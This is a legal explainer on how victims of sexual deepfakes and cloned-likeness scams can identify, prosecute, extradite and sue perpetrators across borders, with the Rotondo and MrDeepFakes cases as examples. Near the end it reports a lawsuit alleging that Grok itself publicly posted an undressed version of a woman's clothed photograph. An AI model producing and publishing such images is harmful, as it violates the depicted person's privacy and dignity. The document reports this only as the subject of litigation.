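The second route is the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a prosecutor or judge in one member state send a production order to any covered provider that offers services in the Union, wherever the company is based or keeps its data. Each provider must name an establishment or legal representative in the Union to receive the orders. The company has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. Denmark and Britain don't take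 part.

Under the Regulation, any criminal offence is enough for an order for subscriber data, or for IP addresses that police want only to identify a user. For content and other traffic data, the offence must carry a maximum prison sentence of at least three years in the country that issues the order, or belong to a short list that includes child sexual abuse and certain payment frauds. The EU directive that requires states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes isn't on the list, and it obliges them only to set a maximum of at least one year.

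France's 2024 offence of sharing a sexual deepfake without consent carries up to two years in prison, or three if the person publishes it online, which just meets the three-year threshold for seeking content. A French prosecutor can therefore seek content about a man who posted a fake on a public website, but probably not about one who sent it to three friends in a private chat. Italy's broader deepfake offence, with its five-year maximum, easily meets the threshold.

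| Offence | Maximum sentence | Fast route | Content data by that route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, creating or requesting | 6 months | UK–US agreement | No |
| England, sharing or threatening to share | 2 years | UK–US agreement | No |
| England, fraud | 10 years | UK–US agreement | Yes |
| Australia, transmitting | 6 years | Australia–US agreement | Yes |
| France, publishing online | 3 years | e-Evidence | Yes |
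| France, sharing privately | 2 years | e-Evidence | No |
| Netherlands, making or possessing | 1 year | e-Evidence | No |
| Italy, harmful deepfakes of any kind | 5 years | e-Evidence | Yes |
| The minimum the EU directive requires | 1 year | e-Evidence | No |

A "yes" in the e-Evidence rows is less certain for the content of messages held by American companies. American law bans them from disclosing it, and the EU has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States that would lift the ban, though it opened talks in 2019 and was still negotiating in 2025. An American company that receives a French order for a user's private messages may therefore have to break one country's law. The Regulation lets the company object, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs the two laws. Orders for subscriber data create no such conflict, because American law already allows the company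 to hand that over. The new European system should therefore work for identifying suspects in every EU offence in the table, including the Dutch one.

The Regulation may not cover nudify tools themselves. It covers services that let users communicate, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. The operator of a site that accepts a photograph, returns a fake and deletes both could argue that the site is neither kind of service.

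The third route, the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, has the best terms of the three for intimate image cases. It would let police send an order for subscriber data directly to a provider in another member country, and ask registrars there who owns a domain name. If the provider doesn't answer within 30 days, the police can ask the provider's government to enforce the order. The protocol sets no minimum sentence for the offence under investigation. But it needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by the end of 2024 only Serbia and Japan had ratified. Britain and the United States have signed, but both would have to ratify before a Manchester officer could use it to get data from an American platform. The newer UN convention on cybercrime is also at an early stage.

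Parliament could bring the British sharing offence up to the agreement's threshold by raising the maximum sentence for it to three years. But choosing a sentence to make an investigative power available is a poor way to write criminal law, and the creation offence would still fall short unless its maximum rose sixfold. The Investigatory Powers Act offers a better model. When police want communications data inside Britain, the Act treats an offence as serious if a breach of somebody's privacy is an integral part of it, whatever the maximum sentence. The two governments could write the same exception into their agreement. The CLOUD Act itself refers only to "serious crime" and sets no sentence threshold.

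### Going to court without the police

A victim can also go to a civil court herself to try to identify the poster. This costs money, but she doesn't have to wait for a prosecutor, and no minimum sentence applies.

In England she would ask the High Court for a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1973 case about patent infringement. She has to show that somebody has arguably wronged her, that she needs the information to take action against him, and that the company got mixed up in the wrong, even innocently, and can supply the information. She normally pays the company's costs as well as her own. Since October 2022 the court's rules have expressly allowed claimants to serve such applications on companies abroad. If an American platform ignores the order, she still has to find a way to enforce it there. The order therefore works best against a company that is in England or wants to stay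 on good terms with English courts.

American courts can compel the platform to identify the poster, and she has three ways to ask for this. If she took the holiday photograph herself, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets her ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena identifying the person who posted the infringing copy, without first filing a lawsuit. But in 2022 a federal judge in California refused to enforce such a subpoena against Twitter, because the user's posts looked like protected commentary and the copyright owner had not shown otherwise. Someone who posts a sexual deepfake of a private woman is much less sympathetic, though the victim should expect to have to argue the point.

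She could also sue the unknown man in the United States as "John Doe" and ask the judge to allow a subpoena to identify him. For the lawsuit, she needs a claim under American law and a good reason to bring it there. American courts protect anonymous speech, so many require evidence that the claim is sound before they will unmask anyone.

A British victim's most natural route is section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which allows a federal court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence for use in a foreign proceeding. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the foreign case need not have begun, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. The judge has discretion, and will consider whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence, whether the applicant is trying to get around a foreign rule, and how heavily the request would burden the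 company. Claimants from Japan have regularly used section 1782 to identify anonymous posters on American platforms.

All three will produce names, email addresses and login records, but not the user's private messages or uploads from the platform, because the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. Platforms often notify a user before they disclose his details, which gives him time to wipe his phone. She should therefore talk to the police about timing before her lawyer files anything. In a criminal case, a US judge can order the company not to notify him.

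### The Manchester case, day by day

Suppose the man posted the images from the anonymous account on day 0 and never logged in again, and the woman learned of them on day 30. The dates below assume that a treaty request takes ten months, the old average, and, more speculatively, that a US court takes two months to get an answer from the platform.

| Day | Police | Her own lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | She reports the images, with saved copies and web addresses | |
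| 32 | Officer has the platform preserve the account's records for 90 days | |
| 35 | Officer asks the platform directly for login records | |
| 50 | | Applies to a US court under section 1782 |
| 65 | No answer; prosecutor sends a treaty request | |
| 110 | | Platform discloses the login address |
| 122 | Preservation lapses unless renewed | Applies in London for an order against the British internet provider |
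| 212 | Renewed preservation ends | |
| 365 | The provider's record of day 0 reaches the 12-month limit | |
| 369 | The treaty request returns the same address | |

The treaty request is four days too late. That result depends on the assumptions, and a quicker officer or a recent login would change it. But any realistic dates leave little time to spare, and a victim who finds the images six months after they went up has none. If the platform had answered on day 35, the police could have had a customer's name within weeks, without a treaty request or an American judge.

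The civil route is fast enough, provided she can afford lawyers in two countries. On day 122 her solicitor is dealing with a British internet provider, which will normally obey an English court. She should ask the American judge at the outset for permission to share the results with the police, because a court may limit how she uses them. The name she gets will be that of the person who pays the internet bill, who could be the man's mother or landlord.

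The watermark is another lead, though a slow one. The company behind the nudify tool may have records of the uploaded holiday photograph, the time and a payment, but it is outside both Britain and the United States. A treaty request to the company's country might take longer than the American one, if a treaty exists. If he paid by card, however, his bank has a record of the payment. Once the police have a suspect in Britain, they can get that record and search his phone under ordinary domestic powers.

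In the cloned actor's case, by contrast, the offence is fraud, which carries a maximum sentence well above the three-year threshold. British police can therefore send the social network an overseas production order for the advertiser's messages and files. They are likely to find a company with a stand-in director and a payment card in someone else's name.

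## Punishing a person who is in another country

Once the police have a suspect's name and address, the options for punishing him depend on where he lives. If the man who made the Manchester images lives in São Paulo, British prosecutors can charge him and wait for him to travel, ask Brazil to extradite him, or send the evidence to Brazilian prosecutors and let them take the case. Some countries, though not Britain, also let a regulator ask a court to fine someone without a criminal charge.

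### Charging him and waiting

Prosecutors need an offence that covers what the person did abroad. If a man in São Paulo makes AI images of someone and shares them with people in Manchester, English law probably doesn't cover making the images, but it may cover sharing them. If a judge issues a warrant for his arrest, it has effect only in the United Kingdom, so the police can use it only if he comes there.

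A Red Notice improves the odds of extraditing a suspect. Interpol, through which national police forces exchange information, uses these notices to ask police everywhere to find a suspect and hold him for extradition. Each country decides whether to arrest someone based on a notice. Interpol normally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least two years. The English sharing offence just meets this threshold, but only if prosecutors can prove the suspect's motive. The creating and requesting offences don't meet it.

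Waiting costs almost nothing, but the police must decide whether to publicise the charge. If they do, other victims may come forward, but the man will know to stay away. If they don't, he may book a holiday, but the woman may have to keep quiet too, possibly for years.

### Asking for him back

Extradition is the formal surrender of a suspect by one country to another for trial. The country seeking the suspect sends the charge, the warrant and a summary of the evidence. A judge in the country where the suspect lives checks the suspect's identity, whether the treaty covers the offence and whether surrender would breach the suspect's rights. A minister often makes the final decision, and the suspect can usually appeal.

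The treaty between Britain and the United States allows extradition only if the conduct can be punished by at least a year in prison in both countries, which is a common threshold. The English offences of creating or requesting a sexual deepfake fall below it, whatever the other country's law provides. Britain couldn't use its six-month creation offence to extradite a man from Seoul who made a sexual deepfake and showed it to nobody, even though South Korea punishes this far more heavily. Sharing one with a provable motive does meet the threshold, as does the American crime of publishing such an image.

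Extradition for a serious offence can sometimes cover a minor one too. If an American court grants Britain extradition for sharing, the treaty also allows it for creation, as long as the original request included that charge and the other conditions are met. A state can normally try a person only for the offences for which he was extradited, so prosecutors should include every charge in the original request.

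Courts judging dual criminality, the requirement that an act be a crime in both countries, generally look at what the accused did, whatever the offence is called. Prosecutors can therefore rely on older crimes that most countries recognise. For example, sending AI fakes of a woman to her employer week after week may be stalking, which easily meets the threshold for extradition.

A suspect's nationality can block extradition even when the request is strong. Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born Brazilians, and Germany surrenders its citizens only to other EU states and international courts. Britain and the United States extradite their own citizens. A British suspect hiding in São Paulo is therefore more likely to be extradited than a native-born Brazilian there.

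### Leaving the case to his own country

A country that won't extradite its citizens can often prosecute them itself. British police would send the case file to Brazil, where a prosecutor would apply Brazilian law. Since 2018, making a montage that places a person in a nude or sexual scene has been a crime in Brazil, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Brazil could try the man for making the images, but English courts probably could not, even if he travelled to England.

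A state can formally ask another state to take over a prosecution, which is called a transfer of proceedings. EU rules adopted in 2024 set out a procedure for these transfers that applies from February 2027. Britain isn't part of that system and relies on ordinary police cooperation.

In an English stalking case that didn't involve deepfakes, the defendant lived in Hampshire and the victim, a travel influencer, lived mainly in Bali. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *R v Robert Keating* (2026), he sent her messages and emails and posted about flights to Bali. English police could reach him without extradition from Indonesia, and a Portsmouth court could try him wherever she received his messages. The Crown Prosecution Service (2026) reports that the court convicted him of two stalking offences in May 2025 and, in June 2026, imposed a hospital order and an indefinite restraining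 order.

If nobody shares a fake, usually only the law of the maker's own country matters. If a man in Manchester makes a sexual deepfake of a woman in Lyon and keeps it on his laptop, English police can charge him, because he made the image in England and the offence doesn't depend on where the woman lives. French prosecutors have nothing to charge him with, because France punishes sharing such images but has no equivalent offence of making them. If the man were in Lyon and the woman in Manchester, probably nobody could charge him.

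| Route for a victim in England | What it needs | If he only made the fake | If he also shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge him and wait | An English offence that covers his conduct, and a visit to Britain | Probably not available | Arguable |
| Red Notice | A maximum sentence of at least two years | No | Only with proof of motive |
| Extradition | A crime in both countries, usually with at least a year in prison, and a state willing to surrender him | No | Only with proof of motive |
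| Prosecution in his own country | An offence there, and a prosecutor who wants the case | Where making is a crime, as in Brazil | Where sharing is a crime |

The woman has no control over a foreign prosecution. She may have to give evidence in another language, and if prosecutors in São Paulo drop the case, she can do little about it from Manchester. An acquittal there could also prevent a later trial in England.

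### "I am not a resident of Australia"

Australia's Online Safety Act bans posting an intimate image without consent if either the poster or the person shown ordinarily lives in Australia. The penalty is civil, so the eSafety Commissioner has to prove the breach only on the balance of probabilities, and the court can't send anyone to prison for it. The first case to reach a penalty was against Antonio Rotondo, who lived in the Philippines. He admitted the facts, which the Federal Court of Australia sets out in *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025).

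Rotondo copied pictures of people from the internet, uploaded them to a web page that generated nudes, and posted the results on MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes that has since closed. Between 15 November 2022 and 27 May 2023 he posted 12 moving images of six Australian residents, all public figures.

By 5 May 2023, he had posted six of the 12. That day the commissioner's office emailed him a removal notice covering images of two of the people, along with a direction to delete those images, post no more of those two people, and confirm in writing that he had complied. He replied that evening, "I am not a resident of Australia," and added that the notice meant nothing to him and that officials should get an arrest warrant if they thought they were right.

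He then posted six more images in three weeks, some in retaliation against people involved in issuing the notice. When the office sent him two fines of A$3,300, he asked whether it had a residential address for him in Australia, and later sent a link to his latest four images. He was right that Australia couldn't make him do anything while he was in the Philippines, although its law had covered him since his first post because the people he targeted lived in Australia.

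On 10 October 2023 Rotondo flew to Brisbane on holiday. The Australian Federal Police told the commissioner he had arrived, and the commissioner began court proceedings on 19 October. The next day the court ordered him to remove nine images and post no others, and made the case papers confidential to protect the people shown. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023), he responded by emailing the papers, which named those people, to the commissioner and 49 other addresses, including newsrooms, and attaching deepfakes of more people.

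On 27 October a federal judge issued a warrant to arrest him for contempt of court. Queensland police arrested him at a Gold Coast apartment that day, but on separate criminal charges, a court heard the following week (The New Daily, 2023).

A week later he gave the commissioner's staff his login details, and they took the images down. The first two had been online for almost a year. In December 2023 Justice Derrington fined him A$25,000 for contempt and gave him some credit for cooperating, but doubted that he would have been so helpful if he had been free and perhaps in another country.

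On 26 September 2025 Justice Longbottom ordered him to pay a further A$343,500 for breaking the Online Safety Act:

| Breach | Number | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images posted in 2022 | 5 | A$15,000 | A$75,000 |
| Image posted in March 2023 | 1 | A$18,500 | A$18,500 |
| Images posted after the notice | 6 | A$35,000 | A$210,000 |
| Ignoring the removal notice | 1 | A$20,000 | A$20,000 |
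| Ignoring the direction | 1 | A$20,000 | A$20,000 |
| Total | | | A$343,500 |

Justice Longbottom fined him more than twice as much for the posts after the notice because he had deliberately defied the law in making them. The maximum penalty was about A$54 million, since each day he ignored the notice or the direction counted as a separate breach, but she treated each of the two refusals as a single course of conduct. The commissioner had asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000.

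### What his holiday changed

The penalty came 875 days after the notice. Rotondo was abroad for the first 158 days and free in Australia for the next 17. The remaining 700 came after his arrest, so his absence accounts for less than a fifth of the delay. His absence mattered much more to the removal of the images, which came down a week after his arrest. Longbottom accepted that they would probably have stayed up without Rotondo's cooperation.

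The case shows that a state can apply its laws to people abroad and enforce them if they visit, but not that Australia could have brought him back from the Philippines. The two countries have an extradition treaty, but a civil penalty can't support an extradition request, and neither judgment mentions any attempt to bring him back. He also flew to Australia after taunting its officials for months, which most offenders would not do. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, calls him a Brisbane man, so he presumably had reasons to return that a foreigner would lack.

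The A$343,500 penalty may never be paid in full. Rotondo told the court he had no money and no capacity to pay. Longbottom accepted that Rotondo was not well resourced, though he had produced no evidence of his finances. Anything he does pay goes to the government, not to the people in the images.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor who gave expert evidence for the commissioner, is more hopeful. In *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* (2025), she argues that the ruling shows regulators can challenge the idea that this abuse is inevitable, and that civil penalties can deter others. That is plausible for people in Australia, but a stranger overseas with no plans to go there could respond by staying away from the country instead of stopping the abuse.

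Rotondo's prison sentence came from different images. On 10 September 2023, a month before his flight, he emailed fake images of staff and pupils at a Brisbane school, and of models from a fashion event, to several schools and the event's organisers. Queensland police therefore already had a criminal complaint when he landed. InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026) reports that a jury convicted him of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material involving a 13-year-old girl. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years. He had already served that time while awaiting the outcome, Information Age reported, but he stayed in custody on other charges.

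The defendant complained that he faced 17 counts for two emails, and said his conduct had not been a crime at the time. Australia's federal deepfake offence did come a year later, but Queensland prosecutors didn't need it because they could use a stalking charge and the state's own law on intimate images. He sent the emails from the Philippines, but they arrived in Queensland, which presumably gave its courts a sufficient connection to him.

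### The man named as running MrDeepFakes

Rotondo was one user of MrDeepFakes. In May 2025 CBC News identified David Do, a hospital pharmacist in Ontario, as the man who ran it, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*. The site paid its video makers in cryptocurrency, and many of the videos were violent. A Danish member of parliament asked his country's justice minister to seek Do's extradition, and Dutch politicians called for the same in August.

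Neither government appears to have sent a request, and both had reason to hesitate because of Canadian law. Until 2026, Canada's offence of distributing intimate images did not cover sexual deepfakes, as the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) explains, so Danish prosecutors relying on a deepfake offence would have struggled to show dual criminality. They might have argued that violent videos were obscene, since publishing obscene material was already a crime in Canada, but that would have been a harder case.

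The new Canadian offence took effect in July 2026. It covers distributing sexual deepfakes or threatening to distribute them, but the department's summary doesn't mention making them. Canada can't apply it to anything done before that date. Whether it could support a foreign extradition request about earlier conduct depends on when the conduct must be a crime in both countries. In the 1999 Pinochet case, Britain's highest court held that the conduct must have been criminal in Britain when the suspect committed it. Under Canada's Extradition Act, the relevant date seems to be when the justice minister authorises the hearing, so a request made now about older videos might meet the test.

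No criminal charge against Do has become public, and the only known proceeding against him is professional. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *Hearing 4539 for Do, David* alleges that he operated the site, posted to it, or both, between about January 2018 and May 2025. The college had not set a date for the hearing, and nobody has ruled on the allegation.

Canadian police didn't always wait for the new offence before laying charges. In May 2026, the Ottawa Police Service's *Multi-jurisdictional investigation into alleged online exploitation and harassment; two men charged* (2026) announced charges in a case involving deepfakes. One of the men, from Nova Scotia, faces 79 charges, including harassment, threats and publishing obscene material, according to CBC News' *How Ottawa police tracked down suspects in AI deepfake investigation* (2026). The allegations remain unproven, but other countries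 would recognise charges of this kind in an extradition request.

### No extradition so far

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly reported case of one country extraditing a person to another solely for a sexual deepfake of an adult. The people successfully prosecuted were either within reach of police at home or, like Rotondo, came home. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was an Ohio man. A Seoul court gave ten years in prison, later reduced to nine, to the main defendant in a case about fakes of dozens of women, many connected with Seoul National University. He spread the images on Telegram, a foreign service, but he was in South Korea himself.

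The lack of cases partly reflects how new the offences are. Extradition can be quick once both countries treat the conduct as serious. In February 2026, German police arrested a Canadian wanted for drug trafficking, acting on a Canadian warrant and a Red Notice, the Western Standard reported. He was back in Canada by mid-April, according to the Canadian federal police statement *Federal investigators dismantle dark web drug network, track suspect to Germany* (RCMP, 2026). Drug trafficking carries long sentences in both countries, and Germany's rule against extraditing its own citizens didn't apply because he wasn't German.

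Those conditions are easier to meet in the cloned actor's case, because a state that finds the people behind the adverts can request their extradition for fraud without mentioning deepfakes. In January 2026 South Korea brought 73 of its nationals back from Cambodia on suspicion of online scams, including a couple accused of using deepfakes in a romance scam that took about 12 billion won. Cambodia was willing to send these Korean citizens home. If the fraudsters in the actor's case are citizens of the country where they work, and that country doesn't extradite its own citizens, the investors will need prosecutors there to pursue the case.

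## Suing for damages across borders

None of Rotondo's penalty goes to the people he depicted. A victim who wants money usually has to sue, and she needs a court that will hear the case, a law that gives her a claim, a lawful way to deliver the papers to the defendant, and a country where he has assets and the courts will enforce the judgment. If any of these is missing, she may recover nothing and still owe legal fees.

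### Finding a court

In the European Union, the Brussels I bis Regulation determines which country's courts can hear a civil case against someone who lives in a member state. The basic rule is that the claimant sues in the defendant's home courts. For a civil wrong such as libel, she can also sue where the harmful event occurred. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, explains that the EU Court of Justice takes this to mean either the place of the act or the place of the harm, but limits what the claimant can recover in the second. A French claimant could sue a French newspaper in Italy only for the harm done by the copies sold there.

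The Court relaxed that limit for the internet. In *eDate* (2011) it let a person sue for all the damage from an online breach of personality rights (rights over one's name, image and private life) at their "centre of interests", usually the place where they live. A woman in Lyon can therefore sue a man in Madrid in a Lyon court. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) the Court held that only a court that can rule on all the damage can order removal, because a web page can't be removed for one country alone. A claimant who wants both damages and removal should therefore sue at home or in the defendant's country.

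If the defendant lives outside the European Union, each member state applies its own rules, though Treppoz notes that most of them also accept the place of the harm. Britain left the Brussels system at the end of 2020. The English High Court can let a claimant sue someone abroad if she suffered damage in England, she has a serious case, and England is the proper place to try it. The Manchester woman should meet that test.

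American courts look at a foreign defendant's dealings with the United States to decide whether they can hear a case against it. In *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), a copyright case, a federal appeals court in California refused jurisdiction over the Polish operator of a pornographic site, although nearly a fifth of the site's visitors were American. In *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2024), the same court was more willing to let a woman sue the foreign companies behind other pornographic sites, partly because they used American delivery networks to load their pages faster for viewers there. That reasoning could apply to the many nudify sites that use Cloudflare. It mostly helps American victims, because the claim has to arise from the defendant's dealings with the United States.

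Some victims hesitate to sue because lawsuits are public. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI, the company behind Grok, keep their names secret because their fear of threats and retaliation was reasonable.

A platform can also avoid a foreign court through its terms of service, which usually send all disputes to its home courts and which most victims have accepted at some point. In *X Corp. v. Masjoody*, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia considered a clause that sent disputes to California. Masood Masjoody, who represented himself, wanted more than $50 million and an order to delete posts that he said defamed him. *B.C. Court of Appeal rules forum selection clause doesn't apply* (Singh, 2025) reports that on 25 March 2025 the court held that the clause did not cover his claim, because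 the terms governed his own use of X and he was complaining about what the public could read about him there.

The same reasoning would help a victim of a sexual deepfake who has an account on the platform, since her complaint is also about what other people see. But Singh (2025), in *Federal Court enforces forum selection clause*, reports that three weeks earlier another Canadian court required a British Columbia business owner to sue in California because her complaint concerned the suspension of her own Instagram account.

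The cloned actor has a better precedent in *Douez v. Facebook*. According to Torys' *SCC* (2017), a British Columbia woman alleged that Facebook had used her name and likeness in adverts shown to other members without her consent. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deborah Louise Douez v. Facebook, Inc* (2017) records that the court found Facebook's clause unenforceable. She and Masjoody both won the right to sue at home, but those rulings did not award them damages.

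### Whose law the court applies

A court that agrees to hear a case may still have to apply another country's law. The EU's Rome II regulation sets common rules on which country's law governs most civil wrongs, but it excludes privacy and personality rights. Each member state therefore applies its own rules to these claims, and the results differ.

Treppoz illustrates this with Khaby Lame, an influencer who was born in Senegal and lives in Italy. Suppose Lame has only Senegalese nationality and an activist in Hungary makes a digital replica of him. An Italian court could hear his claim for all the damage, but under Italian rules, Senegalese law would determine whether Lame has any right over his image. The answer would differ in France. In 1988, a newspaper that had published unauthorised pictures of Farah Diba, the widow of the last Shah of Iran, argued that Iranian law gave her no right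 over her image. France's highest civil court applied French law because the wrong took place in France.

French courts haven't clearly decided where an online wrong takes place. A draft French code would apply the law of the victim's centre of interests. Under that rule, Treppoz argues, an actress such as Catherine Deneuve could sue over an American-made replica of herself in a French court, under French law alone, and ask for worldwide removal. He calls this tool powerful in theory but weak if an American court has to enforce the judgment.

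American judges also disagree about which law applies. Dinwoodie (2026), in a companion article also titled *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, reports nothing close to a consensus in right of publicity cases. Several courts have asked whether a foreign claimant has such a right in her home country. That approach could defeat the cloned actor's American claim if the actor lives in London, where there is no general right of publicity. The actor's lawyer would argue for the law of the state where viewers saw the adverts.

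The Manchester woman faces less risk on this point if she sues in England. Under a 1995 statute, the judge would look to the law of the country where the most significant elements of the wrong took place. Her harm and her photograph are both in England, even if the man worked elsewhere. She could claim for misuse of private information, and for harassment if he acted more than once. No English judgment seems to have settled how the privacy claim applies to a fake nude, but the courts have long accepted that false information can be private.

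### Delivering the papers

Before a court can rule against an absent defendant, the claimant has to serve him, which means giving him formal notice of the case. Between most major countries, service goes through the Hague Service Convention and can take months. The claimant sends the documents, usually with a translation, to an authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them and returns a certificate.

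Serving a lawsuit by email would be faster, but some American courts don't allow it for defendants in China. In July 2021, the South Korean company that owns the children's song "Baby Shark" sued 58 businesses there over alleged counterfeits, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The company served them by email and won default judgments against many of them because they never answered. Two others contested the service. In December 2025, a federal appeals court in New York held that the Hague Service Convention prohibits email service on defendants in mainland China whose addresses are known, according to Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service* (2026). Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Second Circuit Rejects Email Service on Chinese Defendants* (2025) explains that the judges refused to make an exception for urgency.

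The Convention doesn't apply when nobody knows the defendant's address, so an operator who hides his address loses its protection. The claimant still has to show that she looked for him. Fox Rothschild, another law firm, describes a New Jersey case in which a federal judge allowed service by email and a notice on a website after the plaintiffs had investigated the defendant's last known address in China and tried four times to serve a registered agent in New Jersey. In *Linh Nguyen v. Thomas Chase*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let an investor serve the man behind a cryptocurrency pool by Telegram message, which is encouraging for the investors in the cloned-actor case. But in *Todd Yao v. Coco Altatis, et al* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not yet allow a doctor suing a website's publisher for defamation to serve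 papers by email or social media.

English courts are similarly flexible, but a claimant without the defendant's address will usually have to apply for permission to serve him another way, according to a High Court judgment published by The National Archives.

A judgment won after serving the defendant by email can be overturned later, when the claimant has already spent money on the case. Goldman (2026), in *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment*, describes a trademark case in which the winner lost a $13 million judgment because its emailed papers had gone to a spam folder. Claimants can reduce this risk by serving papers through more than one channel and keeping proof that the defendant opened something.

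### Suing the people behind a nudify tool

A New Jersey teenager has tried to sue both a classmate and the nudify tool that she says the classmate used in 2023 on a beach photograph from her Instagram account. The Westfield Leader (2024) reports that no local charges followed, because the authorities could not use the school's information and potential witnesses would not talk or hand over their devices. She sued the classmate in federal court, mainly to learn what images existed. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication on online deception, that people in such cases invoke their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The claims relied partly on child pornography statutes, so answering questions could have exposed the people involved to prosecution.

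In October 2025 she also sued the company behind the tool, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and two people accused of developing it. Both apparently live in Minsk, Belarus, according to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, which also reports that the lawsuit links the tool to fakes of 21 girls in Spain. She wants the court to order the images deleted, take the tool offline and award compensation, Fox News reports. The company says its service can't produce images of minors.

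Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle, since it makes them hard to serve and harder to hold accountable. If they never answer, the court will probably enter a default judgment, which the plaintiff would then have to enforce in the British Virgin Islands, where the company may own nothing, or in Belarus. The case may still be worth bringing. If the defendants do take part, the court can make them disclose documents, and the complaint alleges that several other nudify tools run on their software. The plaintiff also has free help from a Yale Law School clinic, which few victims can count on.

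The clearest example of an operator paying comes from a public lawsuit. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) sued the operators of a group of sites that drew more than 200 million visits in six months. One company settled in 2025 and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, which do not compensate the women in the pictures. Private awards can be far larger but hard to collect. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had spread real intimate images of her. He did not defend himself in court, and her lawyers did not expect to collect most of the money.

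Victims therefore also sue people and institutions closer to home. Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) describes three women who sued companies and several men in their own state's courts. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reports on families who sued a Pennsylvania private school over fakes of at least 59 girls. The families also sued several AI companies that they could not name, but the school can be located and probably has insurance.

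### Taking a judgment abroad

Inside the EU, a judgment from one member state is enforceable in the others without a new trial, with a few exceptions. If the woman in Lyon wins, a Spanish bailiff can act on her French judgment. In *Real Madrid v Le Monde* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that French courts must refuse to enforce a Spanish libel award if enforcement would manifestly breach the freedom of the press. A man who made a sexual deepfake of a private woman could hardly use that argument.

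Most claims over a stolen likeness fall under defamation, privacy or intellectual property, all of which HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) excludes. The convention would otherwise be the obvious instrument for enforcing judgments outside the EU. It has bound the EU since 2023 and Britain since July 2025.

A claimant could sue for something the Convention does not exclude, such as harassment. She would still need one of the listed connections between the defendant and the country that gave the judgment. A civil wrong committed there counts only if it caused death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, which leaves out distress and lost savings. It is enough that the defendant lived there when the case began, so an English harassment judgment against a man then living in Manchester could be enforced against him in Lisbon. It is also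 enough that he argued the merits without objecting to the court's jurisdiction, so well-advised foreign defendants often do not respond to the claim. The country asked to enforce the judgment can still refuse any part of the award that goes beyond compensation, such as punitive damages.

The Convention lets countries enforce judgments it doesn't cover under their own laws, so the claimant has to rely on those laws. English courts will generally enforce a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was in the foreign country when the case began or took part in the case. An American victim with a default judgment against a man in Manchester would therefore probably have to sue him again in England. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice has to approve a foreign judgment before any local court will enforce it.

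The United States has no general treaty on foreign judgments, and in 2010 it made some of them harder to enforce. Congress was reacting to claimants who sued American writers in countries with stricter libel laws. U.S. Congress' *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), known as the SPEECH Act, defines defamation broadly. It includes similar claims that false speech caused emotional distress or put someone in a false light, so it probably covers a judgment over a deepfake. An American court may enforce such a judgment only if the claimant proves two things:

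- The foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or an American court would have found the defendant liable anyway.
- The foreign court's jurisdiction over the defendant would have met American constitutional standards.

If she loses on one of these grounds, she normally pays the other side's lawyers.

The Manchester woman has a reasonable chance of passing the speech test against an individual who made a sexual deepfake. The nudify tool's watermark could hurt her case, because defamation requires a false statement of fact and the man would argue that the watermark showed everyone the picture was fake. She may also struggle to establish jurisdiction if she was his only connection with England. If she sues a platform, the Act also requires the judgment to be consistent with section 230, the American immunity for online services.

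### Suing the platform

In the United States, Section 230 blocks many claims before trial. In July 2026, a judge relied on it to dismiss a case over child sexual abuse material on Apple's iCloud (The American Bazaar, *Court dismisses lawsuit against Apple*, 2026). The Take It Down Act has not changed this for victims because only the FTC can enforce its removal duty. A company that makes the image itself has a weaker defense, and the women suing xAI rely on this. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the lead plaintiff had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and that Grok itself publicly posted the altered version.

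Rulings on adverts that use a person's face without permission have been more promising. Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, but appeals courts disagree on whether that includes a state's right of publicity. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that it does, and let a television newsreader pursue Facebook over an advert that used her photograph. The appeals court in California had ruled the opposite way in 2007.

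The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta in California over adverts that used his likeness to promote fraudulent investments. In June 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on section 230 grounds, because the parties disputed whether Meta's advertising tools had helped to create the adverts. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Meta was liable.

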